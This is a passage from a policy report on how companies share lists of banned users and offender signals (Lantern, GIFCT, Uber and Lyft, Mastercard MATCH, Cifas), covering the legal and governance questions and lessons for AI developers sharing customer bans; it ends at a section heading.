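
### What happened to the accounts

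Companies reported acting against 102,082 accounts in 2024 and 31,504 in 2025 because of Lantern's signals. These figures exclude any action already taken by the company that shared the signal. The account total fell by 69%, although companies uploaded more than three times as many signals and 26 companies reported results, up from ten.

The most likely reason is that companies shared 87% fewer account details. The Tech Coalition calls this decline a problem and wants companies to upload several details about each offender so that others have a better chance of a match. It also asks for signals about more recent events. Old signals often concern accounts that other companies have already dealt with, and offenders have learned to avoid some of the methods that used to catch them.

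A correct signal does not add to the total number of actions if the platform has already removed the account. In one investigation, Meta shared details of a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into making abuse material. Some of the signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. The matches gave the two companies more confidence in their earlier decisions but led to no new action.

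But the drop in account details cannot easily explain the whole change. Companies acted against about two accounts for every account detail uploaded in 2024, and about four and a half in 2025. Some of these actions probably came from other kinds of signal, since a link to abuse material can lead to everyone who posted it. Others may have come from older signals. One company that joined Lantern in 2024 compared past signals with recent activity on its platform and found users discussing the abuse of their own children.

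Alternatively, 2024 may have been the unusual year. The Tech Coalition gives a total of 164,575 accounts for 2023 to 2025, which leaves 30,989 for 2023, almost the same as in 2025. Reporting is voluntary and companies are still changing how they count, so a single large company could have caused much of the jump in 2024.

The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The 2025 report gives the number of accounts as 31,504 in one place and 31,485 in another. It counts 17,778 pieces of content and 27,646 web addresses, but the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* reverses those two numbers. These slips hardly change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences.

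A more serious limitation is that the figures count actions whether or not they were correct. The Tech Coalition describes the 2025 totals as the minimum confirmed impact because some companies did not report everything they did. That is fair as a count of actions, but the published total would be the same even if 5% of the 31,504 accounts, or about 1,575, had belonged to innocent people. To estimate an error rate, one would need to know how many accounts companies investigated and how many decisions they later reversed.

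In the 2024 username pilot, platform B acted on 73.5% of the names platform A sent, a figure that is closer to a success rate.

A may still have been right about the other 26.5%, since an offender may have abandoned the account or B may have been unable to find enough evidence. Some of the 73.5% may be mistakes, because B's investigators knew what A suspected and may have read ambiguous behaviour as confirmation. Still, it is encouraging that a company with access to the accounts found grounds to act on nearly three quarters of them. The Tech Coalition published only the percentage, so B may have checked a few dozen accounts or many thousands.

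### Does the second company really check?

Lantern's main protection against mistakes is its rule that a company receiving a signal must do its own review before acting. But BSR reported in 2023 that, while most participants reviewed signals manually, others "may automatically action signals" without verifying a violation on their own platform. BSR did not name these companies or say how many there were, and its "may" leaves some doubt about whether any had done so. Ten companies were taking part at the time, so even one or two would have been a sizeable share.

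Some companies are likely to skip the review. Manual checks take time, and BSR found that some participants had few moderators. It also warned that laws could pressure companies to act on every signal they received. Ignoring a correct warning about a child abuser would badly damage a company's reputation, whereas banning an innocent person loses it one user and few people will hear of it.

The Tech Coalition has since tightened its checks on members. Since 2024, applicants have had to confirm in more detail that they have staff to review signals and investigate cases. Members also complete yearly training and a compliance survey. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 failed to meet the requirements and had to leave. All 30 companies due to complete them in 2025 did so. The coalition does enforce its requirements, but the survey relies on companies answering honestly. A more direct test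 would be to share signals about harmless test accounts and see whether any member closed them.

Automation will make this more important. In 2025, 22 participants used Lantern through a user interface and only five through a programming interface, which lets a company's software retrieve signals directly. The Tech Coalition wants more companies to use the programming interface because it makes matching easier. Companies can automate matching and still have a person make the final decision, but once software handles every step before that decision, automating the decision too takes little extra work.

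Even a company that follows the rule may depend heavily on what another company tells it. In one case, Meta was helping police investigate the production and sale of child abuse material. It shared signals through Lantern, along with an explanation of the case. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to identify 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases. Block closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them to the authorities. Law enforcement later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

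According to the Tech Coalition, Block would have struggled to connect the payments with child exploitation without Meta's help. Block could check that the payments existed and who had made them, but a payment for abuse material can look just like any other, so Block needed Meta's description of the case to tell the difference. The arrests support Meta's suspicions about the network as a whole but do not show that all 18 account holders were guilty.

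Other payment companies in Lantern had similar trouble. During the trial that brought them into the programme, they could investigate more effectively when a signal included the date and amount of a confirmed transaction, but they still had difficulty getting enough context.

An AI developer that received another developer's ban would often be in Block's position. Developer A might ban a customer who used a login script to steal passwords, and the customer might then ask developer B for help with a similar script. The request would look ordinary, and only A would know about the theft, so B would need A's explanation however long it investigated. A useful warning would therefore have to include some of the evidence behind the ban, or at least a fairly detailed summary of it.

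### Why these categories suit a shared list

Child abuse material is unusually well suited to a shared list because it is illegal in most of the world, companies broadly agree that it should not be on their services, and a trained reviewer can usually identify it by viewing the file. Very few people have a legitimate reason to post it.

A person who shares a picture of real child abuse may be trying to condemn it, and Lantern has a tag for material that people share to express outrage at such abuse. A platform should remove the picture whatever the person's motive, but it would be a mistake to tell every other company that the person is a child abuser. This difficulty arises when companies list people rather than files.

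Companies also agree less about behaviour than about pictures. Lantern's tag for the early stage of grooming covers an adult who persistently seeks a child's trust in inappropriate ways, such as excessive compliments, intrusive questions or requests to keep the contact secret. The tag can apply before anything sexual has happened. BSR warned that companies have no standard definition of grooming, and that the programme could gradually extend to behaviour it was never meant to cover. A company that receives the tag can reduce this uncertainty by reading the adult's messages, but only if the adult has also contacted children on its service.

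Many kinds of AI misuse are even harder to classify. A penetration tester differs from an intruder in having a contract with the network's owner, which both developers might not have seen. A tag such as "network intrusion" would fit both customers.

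## Lists of banned people in ride-hailing, payments and fraud prevention

Companies in some industries already share bans as well as leads. Uber and Lyft tell each other about drivers they have removed for sexual assault, card-payment companies list the merchants they have dropped, and British banks list customers they believe have committed fraud. The company that receives one of these entries usually can't see the evidence behind it, just as an AI developer usually couldn't see the evidence behind another developer's ban.

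### Drivers removed by Uber and Lyft

Uber and Lyft launched the Industry Sharing Safety Program in March 2021. Before then, a driver whom one company had removed over a reported rape could apply to the other and might well pass its background check. Lyft explained that the checks draw on legal records, and victims of sexual assault often do not go to the police (Liedtke 2021, *Uber, Lyft team up on database to expose abusive drivers*). The programme covers drivers and delivery people in the US, and Uber still lists it among its safety measures (*Our commitment to safety*).

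A company can list someone on only six grounds. One is a fatal physical assault. The other five are sexual acts without consent: penetration, attempted penetration, touching a sexual body part, kissing a sexual body part, and kissing a non-sexual body part. These five come from a taxonomy of 21 kinds of sexual assault and misconduct, which also includes verbal threats and leering. According to *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Uber is less confident in how it classifies the other 16 kinds because the reports are more subjective and harder to sort consistently. Uber gave this as a reason for not publishing figures on those 16 kinds. The same problem would make them a poor basis for a shared list.

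GAO found that Uber and Lyft received 4,469 reports of the five listed kinds of sexual assault in 2021 and 2022. Some of the people accused were passengers. The companies do not appear to have published how many drivers they have put on the list.

HireRight, a background-check firm, runs the programme. Uber and Lyft chose a third party partly because of legal concerns about competitors seeing each other's personnel matters. According to HireRight's *What is the Industry Sharing Safety Program?*, the firm receives only the data it needs to match a driver across platforms. It never sees the complaint and does not judge whether the accusation is credible. In *Sharing to Build a Safer Industry*, Uber's chief legal officer writes that HireRight also makes sure participants follow best practices (West, 2021). Both accounts can be true, but without seeing complaints HireRight can check only whether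 a company has a proper procedure, not whether a particular driver did what the entry implies.

HireRight describes the basis for an entry as "credible allegations". Uber's own standard for banning someone accused of sexual assault seems lower. According to its safety report for 2019 and 2020, Uber does not require conclusive proof, corroboration or a finding that the accuser is credible. A person does review every case before Uber removes a driver. Uber's *2021-2022 US Safety Report* adds that its staff contact everyone involved, including the accused, and collect evidence such as location data and messages.

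This standard is reasonable because an assault in a car often has no witnesses, and requiring corroboration would leave many dangerous drivers free to change companies. An AI developer has less need for this standard because it usually has a record of what the customer typed. The developer may still misjudge what the customer meant to do, but it can require evidence from its own logs before it lists anyone.

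Uber told Liedtke that a company that finds a driver on the list may still accept the driver after its own investigation. But the company may have little evidence to examine. If the reported assault happened during a Lyft ride, Uber has no trip data or messages from that ride, and HireRight cannot supply the complaint. Uber would have to either trust Lyft's report or accept the driver and risk its passengers' safety. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) includes removal from another platform as a reason a driver may lose access.

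Lawsuits over assaults by drivers give a company more reason to fear accepting a dangerous driver than refusing an innocent one. In February 2026, a California federal judge ordered Lyft to hand over records about four men who had driven for both Lyft and Uber and had allegedly assaulted Uber passengers. The judge thought the records could help show what Uber might have learned if the two companies had structured their programme differently, Top Class Actions (2026) reported. In a separate case, an Arizona jury awarded $8.5 million to a passenger who sued Uber over an alleged assault by a driver.

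A driver who wants to contest an entry has to deal with several companies. Lyft holds the evidence, HireRight holds the entry, and Uber decides whether the person may drive for Uber. In Colorado, Uber gives drivers 30 days to appeal against a removal and normally answers within 14 days. Uber's general policy is weaker. It says drivers should be able to request a review "outside of the most serious cases", but the shared list consists of those cases.

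HireRight also handles disputes about its background reports, and aims to finish within 30 days, or 45 in special cases. HireRight's *Dispute the Accuracy of Your Uber Background Check* tells drivers that only Uber can reinstate them, even after a successful dispute. Neither West's launch statement nor HireRight's description of the programme gives an expiry date for entries.

### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

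A shop that accepts cards needs an acquirer, a bank or payment company that processes the payments and passes the money to the shop. When an acquirer drops a shop for fraud, the shop can apply to another. The next acquirer can learn about the shop's removal from a list called the Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants (MATCH), which Mastercard now calls MATCH Pro.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires an acquirer to search the list before it signs a merchant. When the relationship ends, even by the merchant's choice, the acquirer must add the merchant within five days if it has "reason to believe" that one of the defined grounds exists. An entry can name up to five owners, so a person who closes a listed business and opens another may still turn up in a search.

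*Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro*, an article in the payments trade magazine The Green Sheet, lists eleven grounds for adding a merchant to MATCH. They include excessive fraud, illegal transactions and breaches of the card industry's data security standard, but also insolvency, which need not involve dishonesty.

One ground for listing, excessive chargebacks, has a numerical test. A chargeback is a card payment that the customer's bank reverses, for example because the goods never arrived. A merchant meets the test if its chargeback ratio exceeds 1.5% and its Mastercard chargebacks total at least $5,000 over three months, according to The Green Sheet. Suppose a shop takes 1,000 Mastercard payments in that time and banks reverse 20 of them, or 2%. The shop qualifies for the list if those 20 payments total $6,000, but it should stay off the list if they total $4,000.

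The shop can check those figures against its own records. No similar count could distinguish an intruder from a penetration tester. Most of the other grounds on Mastercard's list also leave room for judgement, and the rules let an acquirer add a merchant when it only suspects that a ground applies.

Mastercard explicitly allows acquirers to accept listed merchants. But according to The Green Sheet, many acquirers reject every listed merchant, whatever the reason for the listing, and merchants who do find an acquirer pay much more. If most acquirers reject listed merchants, the effect on a merchant is nearly the same as if Mastercard had prohibited acquirers from accepting it.

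Entries last five years and are usually removed earlier only if the acquirer made a mistake or the merchant has fixed a data security failing. A merchant must send its removal request to the acquirer that listed it, which has to reply within 30 days and tell the merchant the reason code and which acquirer made the entry. These duties are an improvement, since acquirers previously had no obligation to answer, but the acquirer still judges its own entry.

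The Green Sheet describes four wrongful entries that acquirers later withdrew:

- A processor froze two accounts by mistake and restored them, but the entries stayed on the list.
- An acquirer listed a merchant for billing settings that its own sales partner had approved.
- An acquirer listed a merchant for excessive chargebacks although it was below the threshold.
- An acquirer dropped a merchant because of a public controversy and recorded the reason as fraud.

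The examples come from lawyers who handle these disputes, so they don't show how often acquirers make mistakes. The last one is a particular concern for AI, because a developer might close an account because the customer embarrassed it, and a vague category such as "harmful use" would let it present that decision to competitors as a safety matter.

Mastercard's penalties may also encourage acquirers to list too many merchants. Mastercard can penalise an acquirer that fails to make a required entry, and the acquirer may also lose a case brought by the next acquirer that signs the merchant. Mastercard can penalise an acquirer for leaving an error uncorrected too, but that risk arises later and usually only if the merchant complains, so an acquirer in doubt will probably list the merchant.

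If an acquirer searches MATCH for a merchant and finds nothing, MATCH can still alert it if another acquirer lists the merchant within the next 365 days. This feature would be especially useful to AI developers, because a list checked only at sign-up would miss people who already had accounts with other developers when one banned them.

### Fraud markers in the UK

Cifas is a British non-profit whose members include banks, insurers and phone companies. It runs the National Fraud Database, where members record people and businesses they believe have committed or attempted fraud, for example by lying in a loan application. Members recorded more than 421,000 cases in 2024. Many of these are cases of identity fraud, in which the person named may be the victim.

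Cifas has the strictest standard of proof of the three. To list someone, a member must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime. The evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous enough that the member could confidently report the person to the police, and the conduct must fit one of Cifas's defined case types. The member must normally also have refused or withdrawn its own product because of the fraud. The standard does not require a conviction or a police investigation.

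Other members see the entry, usually called a marker, when the person applies to them. Cifas does not allow members to refuse an application because of the marker alone, so they are supposed to investigate first. Cifas usually keeps a marker for suspected fraud for six years and a record about a victim of impersonation for 13 months.

The dispute process has more stages than the ones for drivers and merchants. The person complains first to the member that made the entry, and can then ask Cifas to review it. If the member is a financial firm, the person can usually also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free and independent body that can order the firm to remove the marker.

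Suppose a student receives £2,000 from a friend, who asks her to pass it on to somebody else. The money turns out to be the proceeds of a scam, and the bank closes her account and records a marker against her for misusing it. Her statement shows the payments, so nobody disputes that the money passed through her account. As with the penetration tester, the dispute is about what accurate records mean. Here it depends on whether she knew where the money came from, and the bank may have closed her account without asking her.

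In cases like this, the ombudsman has repeatedly held that the bank needs evidence, not just suspicion, that the customer knowingly took part. It has ordered banks to remove markers that did not meet this standard. These decisions cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because they cover only people who complained, and many people learn they have a marker only when another bank turns them down. But they do show that an outsider with access to the bank's evidence can reach a different conclusion under the same standard.

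### How the three lists compare

| | Uber and Lyft's programme | MATCH | Cifas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | HireRight, a background-check firm | Mastercard | Cifas, a non-profit membership body |
| Who is on it | Drivers and delivery people | Merchants and their owners | People and businesses |
| Grounds | Five kinds of sexual assault, and fatal physical assault | Eleven, from fraud to insolvency | Defined types of fraud |
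| Standard of proof | Credible allegation | Reason to believe that a ground exists | Reasonable grounds, with evidence fit for the police |
| Duty of the receiving company | May accept the driver after its own investigation | Must search before signing, and may accept the merchant | Must not refuse because of the marker alone |
| Duration | No published limit found | Five years | Usually six years for suspected fraud |
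| Where to dispute an entry | The listing company, or HireRight | The acquirer that made the entry | The member, then Cifas, then usually an ombudsman |

The companies that share these lists often know who their customers are, which gives the lists' operators an advantage over GIFCT and Lantern. Uber checks drivers' documents and compares a live photograph with the profile picture, and acquirers and banks ask for the names and addresses of the people they deal with. A listed person therefore can't avoid detection just by opening a new email account. Most AI developers know much less about an ordinary customer.

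Even with better identification, the wrong person can be blamed. Criminals use stolen identities to open merchant accounts, and MATCH has a separate reason code for this. Mastercard tells acquirers to take extra care with these entries because the real person may not know someone has used their name. An AI list would need something similar for stolen access keys.

Like GIFCT and Lantern, MATCH and Cifas define what members may share, but they also fix how long an entry lasts and tell the listed party where to complain. Expiry matters less for a hash because the content it identifies, such as a video of a murder, does not change over time as a person can.

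All three operators say that the receiving company should make its own decision. MATCH is the clearest example of why this may not help, because many acquirers refuse everyone on it. People who are refused can also lose a job, a bank account or a business, and the wait for a decision can harm them even if they win. A merchant that cannot take cards for 30 days may go out of business before the acquirer replies.

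### When a shared file becomes a consumer report

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates many files of this kind, including some that have nothing to do with credit. Whether it applies depends on who provides the information and how others use it. Three conditions must hold for a communication to be a consumer report:

1. It comes from a consumer reporting agency, which is a person or body that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply reports to others. The agency may charge fees or dues, or work as a non-profit cooperative.
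2. It bears on a consumer's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. A consumer here means any individual.
3. Somebody uses it, expects to use it, or collected it to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act permits. The permitted purposes include a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer starts.

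The driver programme appears to fall under the Act. The 2021 news report *Uber and Lyft to finally share names of drivers deactivated* calls HireRight a consumer reporting agency, and HireRight refers drivers to a summary of their rights under the Act. But most drivers are independent contractors, and US courts have disagreed about whether the Act's employment rules protect contractors. MATCH is harder to classify because its entries are mainly about businesses, although they also name owners. Cifas operates under British law.

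When the Act applies, the agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. It generally cannot report adverse information that is more than seven years old, apart from criminal convictions. A company that refuses someone because of a report must give them an adverse action notice that names the agency, says that the agency did not make the decision, and explains their right to a free copy of the report and to dispute it. An employer must also give the person a copy of the report before taking adverse action.

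The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explains in *Contact this company to request your report* that a person can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in the report. The reporting agency must then reinvestigate for free, normally within 30 days, with up to 15 more if the person sends further information. It must also pass the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, which must investigate too. If the reporting agency cannot verify the information, it must correct or delete it.

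A loose watchlist match can flag the wrong person, as happened in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. The credit bureau TransUnion offered businesses an alert for customers who might be on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. It compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after his report carried an alert, although he only shared a name with people on the list.

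The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with false alerts. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to sue over the inaccuracy because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, since nobody outside TransUnion had seen their alerts. The legal risk of a shared ban list would therefore rise sharply once a false match reached a member.

### Would the Act cover a list of AI bans?

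No court appears to have decided this, and the answer would probably depend on how developers built the list. Suppose a non-profit body collects bans from several developers, and developer B checks each new customer against them. The body assembles information about individuals and supplies it to others, and an accusation of computer crime concerns a person's character. B uses the information to decide whether to accept a customer who has applied for an account. On that reading, the list meets all three conditions.

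ChexSystems is a close precedent from banking. It tells US banks about people whose previous accounts other banks closed for reasons such as suspected fraud, and it operates as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act can therefore cover a file that helps companies decide whom to accept as an ordinary customer, such as a current account holder, even when no loan, insurance policy or job is involved.

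Developers could reply that Congress wrote the Act for decisions about credit, insurance and work, and that losing a chatbot account is less serious. Some courts have read the clause on other business transactions narrowly for similar reasons. This argument is weaker for programmers who need the model to earn a living, though they may use it through a company account, and the Act does not protect companies.

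They could also say that entries are leads for security teams and do not determine who may have an account. This would help only if members used them that way. In 2012, the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges under the Act. Spokeo had added a statement to its terms that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC alleged that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters and had not made sure that those recruiters stopped using them for hiring.

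Companies would have a better chance of staying outside the Act if they told each other about bans directly instead of keeping a central list. The Act excludes a report that contains only the reporting company's own transactions or experiences with the person. This exclusion probably applies if company A tells company B that it banned a customer and describes only what the customer did on A's service. It would not cover B if B passed A's warning to company C, or an operator that pooled everyone's warnings.

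The exclusion gives developers a reason to choose private warnings over a formal list. That could leave a wrongly accused customer worse off. Under this Act, B would not have to disclose that a warning had influenced its decision, so the customer would not know whom to ask, and no agency would have to reinvestigate.

Coverage would also have drawbacks. A real intruder would learn from the adverse-action notice that a list existed and that B had found them on it, and could then try again with new details. A would have to keep enough of the conversations, perhaps for years, to answer a dispute, because the operator would have to delete any entry it could not verify.

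Even then, the Act might not help the penetration tester. If the entry states only that A banned the tester for suspected network intrusion, A can truthfully confirm that it did. Some US courts accept technical accuracy as a defence, while others also consider whether a true statement is seriously misleading. The tester would have a much better chance if the entry had to state what A believed the tester had done and why, because a signed contract could disprove that claim.

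## Who may join and who governs

Companies that join a shared list can usually read what others have put on it, and most can add entries. A careless member can therefore harm people who have never used its service. GIFCT and the Tech Coalition both screen applicants, but GIFCT mostly looks at a company's public policies, while the Tech Coalition looks more closely at whether an applicant to Lantern has the staff and security to handle personal information.

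### Joining GIFCT

GIFCT's *Membership* sets six criteria. A company must:

1. publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity on its service;
2. be able to review and act on users' reports and appeals, and explain how users can make them;
3. use automated moderation tools, or show interest in tools such as the hash database;
4. publish regular transparency reports that include the number of takedowns;
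5. commit publicly to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and explain how they apply to its moderation;
6. support civil society groups that challenge terrorism and violent extremism, for example by consulting them on its policies.

After a company applies, staff of GIFCT's Membership Advisory Program compare its policies with the six membership criteria and help it meet any that it doesn't yet meet. Once it meets all six, the program carries out a human rights review. GIFCT, its members and its Operating Board then confirm the company as a member.

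This process can change how a company behaves. Of the platforms that worked with the programme in 2025, six made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency report, according to GIFCT. But most of the criteria concern what a company has written down. The second criterion would entitle a wrongly banned penetration tester to an appeal, yet a company can have an appeals process that almost never reverses a mistake.

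To use the hash database, members must also enter into the information-sharing agreement and comply with a code of conduct. AI developers could take a similar approach, letting new members join general discussions of threats before they see the names of banned users.

GIFCT introduced compulsory dues in 2025. That year it spent about $1.2 million on member support, which includes admissions and other work, and $216,000 on incident response and the hash database combined. These figures suggest that the database is a fairly small part of GIFCT's costs.

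### Joining Lantern

A company can apply to Lantern without belonging to the Tech Coalition, and it pays nothing. It needs staff to review signals and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their information. If it passes the compliance review, it signs a legal agreement with the other participants. The Tech Coalition then grants it access to the signals on ThreatExchange.

The checks continue after admission. Alongside the yearly training and compliance survey, each company completes a data protection assessment, which examines how it uses, shares and protects signals. In 2024, one of the 26 companies could not meet these requirements, even after the Tech Coalition tried to help.

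The Tech Coalition did not name that company or explain which requirement it had missed. Another participant stayed in the programme but declined to appear in the report, so the public could identify only 24 of the 26. A person whose email address was in Lantern could not have learned from the report which companies could read it. Expulsion ends a company's access but does not reverse any bans the company has already made.

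Many participants read more signals than they contribute. Only 15 of the 31 companies enrolled at the end of 2025 had shared signals that year, up from eight in 2024. The Tech Coalition expects companies to contribute regularly but gives new ones time to start. A company that only reads signals can still make its platform harder for offenders to use, but the others may tire of supplying it, particularly if it competes with them.

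### Members that can only receive

The Tech Coalition tested its receive-only membership for payment companies in a pilot from August 2024 through the first half of 2025. The participating technology companies were Meta, Snap and the file-sharing service Mega, and the payment companies were Cash App, PayPal and Western Union.

The Tech Coalition limited what the financial companies could see. They used a separate database and had no access to Lantern's general signals. A technology company could send them a signal only after confirming that the case involved money, such as a payment for abuse material. In the application, the Coalition also asked them how they would avoid acting against too many accounts.

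The technology companies shared 1,935 signals, which helped start 108 investigations, according to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*. The ratio of about 18 signals per investigation isn't a success rate, because several signals can concern one suspect and the Tech Coalition did not publish how many investigations confirmed abuse. The Tech Coalition made the arrangement permanent, starting with US institutions, and has since announced an expansion to financial institutions worldwide.

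Receive-only access helps protect privacy because payment records, which reveal a great deal about a person, don't flow back through Lantern to social media companies. US law also forbids a bank to disclose that it has reported a customer's suspicious activity to the government, which would complicate sharing in that direction.

The ban on sending does less for someone wrongly accused. A payment company that can't add entries can still close an account because of one, and losing the ability to pay for things may hurt more than losing a social media profile. BSR, which reviewed the pilot, treated access to financial services as a gateway to other rights. The separate database probably protects people more than the ban on sending does, since a company can't act on a signal it never sees.

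AI developers could use the same class of membership for payment firms or for cloud companies that rent out computing power. The reverse, a send-only membership, might be safer for a small AI developer with one overworked investigator. The developer could report people it had caught misusing its models, but could not turn customers away based only on another company's report. Neither GIFCT nor Lantern appears to offer send-only membership.

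### AI companies that already belong

GIFCT counts five of its 39 members as AI providers. To join, Anthropic had to meet the same criteria as a social network, including those on appeals and transparency reports. Anthropic is not among the hash database's listed users, probably in part because the database helps most with videos that people post for others to watch, which is not how most people use Claude. It can still receive GIFCT's bulletins after attacks and use its library of research for members.

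OpenAI is one of the 35 companies that the Tech Coalition lists as Lantern participants. It also has a say in how the Tech Coalition works, because the leader of its child safety investigations sits on the board, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. Google and Meta, which run platforms and develop AI models, also have board seats.

The AI companies in Lantern are not yet a major source of its warnings about AI. In 2025, social media companies supplied all 5,641 signals that Lantern classed as AI-related. All were web addresses, most commonly for services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI services and to set up a group where they could work out what to share.

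These memberships show that leading developers will accept screening by a body that other technology companies control, at least for terrorism or child abuse. They have also formed their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing the names of banned customers would be a bigger step for them, since they compete for those customers.

### Who makes the decisions

GIFCT's founders still have the most power over it. In 2022 the Operating Board consisted only of Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube (GIFCT, 2022). Today Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats, and the other members elect up to two more companies each year. GIFCT's *Governance* lists Discord and Twitch as the elected members for 2026, with Meta as chair. If the board decides by simple majority, the three founders can outvote both elected members by voting together.

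Twitter, now called X, left GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its own trust and safety work. The Jerusalem Post had earlier relayed a Sunday Times report that some GIFCT members were worried about Hamas content on X and thought X's seat on the board damaged the group's credibility. It is unclear whether these concerns contributed to the departure. X had also shared information outside GIFCT, as a regular contributor to Lantern in 2024.

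A voluntary body can't stop a large member from leaving. If a company left a shared ban list, its users would no longer be checked against the list, and its old entries might remain with nobody responsible for them. Other members can still use a departed company's hashes to recognise videos, but they can't reconstruct why it banned someone.

Outsiders can advise GIFCT through its Independent Advisory Committee, whose members come from civil society, governments and international bodies. The committee's chair attends Operating Board meetings but cannot vote. Under GIFCT's terms of reference (2026), the board must respond formally to the committee's recommendations but does not have to follow them. GIFCT pays the chair and employs the committee's secretariat. The committee receives board papers and meeting summaries but has no stated right to inspect the material behind the hashes.

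The terms require at least 60% of the committee's members to come from non-governmental bodies. GIFCT's public list has ten civil society members, six governments, the European Union and a UN counter-terrorism body. The non-governmental share is therefore 56%, or 58% including the chair, who also works for a non-governmental organisation. It reaches 60% only if the EU and the UN count as non-governmental, which would be an odd reading of the terms. Vacant seats may explain the shortfall.

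Lantern has no comparable committee. The Tech Coalition runs it, under a board of senior staff from member companies, and does not admit governments, police, charities or researchers. Outside scrutiny comes mainly from BSR, which the Tech Coalition hires. Meta's role is unusually large. It hosts Lantern free of charge, has a seat on the board, and supplied the first signals in several of the cases the Tech Coalition has published. The free hosting has kept Lantern cheap to join, but AI developers might hesitate to store their bans on a system that a rival operates.

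### Secrecy and government influence

Fifteen human rights and civil liberties organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, refused to apply for seats when GIFCT was setting up its advisory committee. In an open letter published by the Association for Progressive Communications, they warned that civil society members would be "window-dressing" unless GIFCT changed its approach.

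The signatories opposed having governments on the committee because they were concerned about accountability. A government that orders a post removed by law may have to defend the order in court. If it instead persuades companies to prohibit such posts in their terms of service, the post can disappear worldwide without court review. The signatories also feared that charities would speak less freely alongside governments that might fund them, watch them or retaliate against them.

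Critics objected to the hash database because nobody outside the member companies could check what was in it. Nobody can tell from a hash whether the original video was propaganda or a journalist's record of a war crime. Although each company can decide what to remove, critics expected small companies that could not afford reviewers to delete every match automatically.

GIFCT has acted on parts of the letter. The letter called for a public, independent assessment of the risks to human rights, and GIFCT commissioned one from BSR, which was published in 2021. The elected board seats follow a recommendation in that assessment. GIFCT also publishes its taxonomy and the number of hashes under each label. The wider taxonomy partly addresses the letter's complaint that GIFCT concentrated on Islamist material.

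Governments remain on the committee, but they must be in the minority and belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to support human rights online. This requirement excludes some of the governments most likely to demand censorship, but it doesn't resolve the objection about informal pressure, which democratic governments can also apply.

The largest unmet demand seems to be an external audit of the content behind the hashes. The signatories suggested that GIFCT or each company keep a continually updated collection of that content. According to GIFCT's 2025 report, this is difficult in practice because companies delete the original files when their retention periods end, in line with privacy law. Auditors could instead examine the files behind a random sample of new hashes before companies delete them. This would give outsiders an error rate for recent entries,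 though not for older ones.

A ban list would need such an audit more than a hash database does, and the audit would be more intrusive because the auditor would have to read customers' conversations. Lantern excludes governments, which avoids the problem of having them on a committee, but it also excludes the charities and researchers who might look for mistakes. Governments can still ask for data. Three Lantern participants told the Tech Coalition in 2024 that they had received requests for information related to the programme. The Tech Coalition's own policy is to refuse such requests where it can and otherwise to disclose as little as the law allows.

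### Wide or strict membership

If few platforms share a list, offenders can move to many others. The newsletter newpublic, in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, cited the video host Streamable as an example of an important service outside GIFCT. TikTok was also outside at the time but has since joined.

Leaving a company out can create a larger gap than its size suggests. If ten AI developers shared bans and an eleventh did not, people banned by the ten would have good reason to try the eleventh, even if few others used it. That developer might also be a start-up with no transparency report and nobody to investigate signals, so the admission rules would exclude the company that most needed the warnings. Refusing a smaller rival can also raise competition questions.

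Admitting everyone also raises the risk that a member leaks or misuses the list. As an illustration, suppose each member independently has a 1% chance each year of leaking the list or seriously misusing it. With n members, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten members and 30% for 35. A leaked hash database would mostly help people avoid detection, but a leaked ban list would expose everyone on it as a suspected criminal, so it makes sense to be stricter about who may read a ban list.

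BSR told the Tech Coalition that it would have to strike this balance in Lantern, and added that small companies might rely on the programme instead of doing their own moderation. An AI developer that checked new customers against a list and then stopped watching them would miss anyone misusing its models who had not been caught before.

Foreign developers make it harder to decide who may join. Some of the users OpenAI banned had shown an interest in DeepSeek, so a list that excluded DeepSeek would leave out a service they might turn to. But if DeepSeek joined, American companies would be sending it accusations about their customers, and the Chinese government could order it to hand those accusations over. Chinese developers could reasonably raise the same objection about American members and American courts.

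Lantern partly avoids this problem because, since 2024, it has let a company send a signal to chosen partners instead of all participants. If developer A saw a banned customer discussing an account at B, it could send the accusation to B alone instead of to 35 companies. This works only when A knows where the person is going. In the hypothetical case of the intruder who opens an account at B the next day, A would not know to warn B.

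## Correcting a wrong entry: notice, appeal and removal

A company that wrongly bans someone can correct the mistake by restoring the account. If it has also shared the ban, other companies may have acted on it, and restoring one account won't undo what they did. Suppose developer A mistakenly bans a penetration tester and adds them to a shared list, and developer B then closes the tester's account too. The tester has a contract showing that the owner of the network they were testing hired them. Before the contract can help, they have to learn that the entry exists and find someone who can remove it.

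### Where a user can complain

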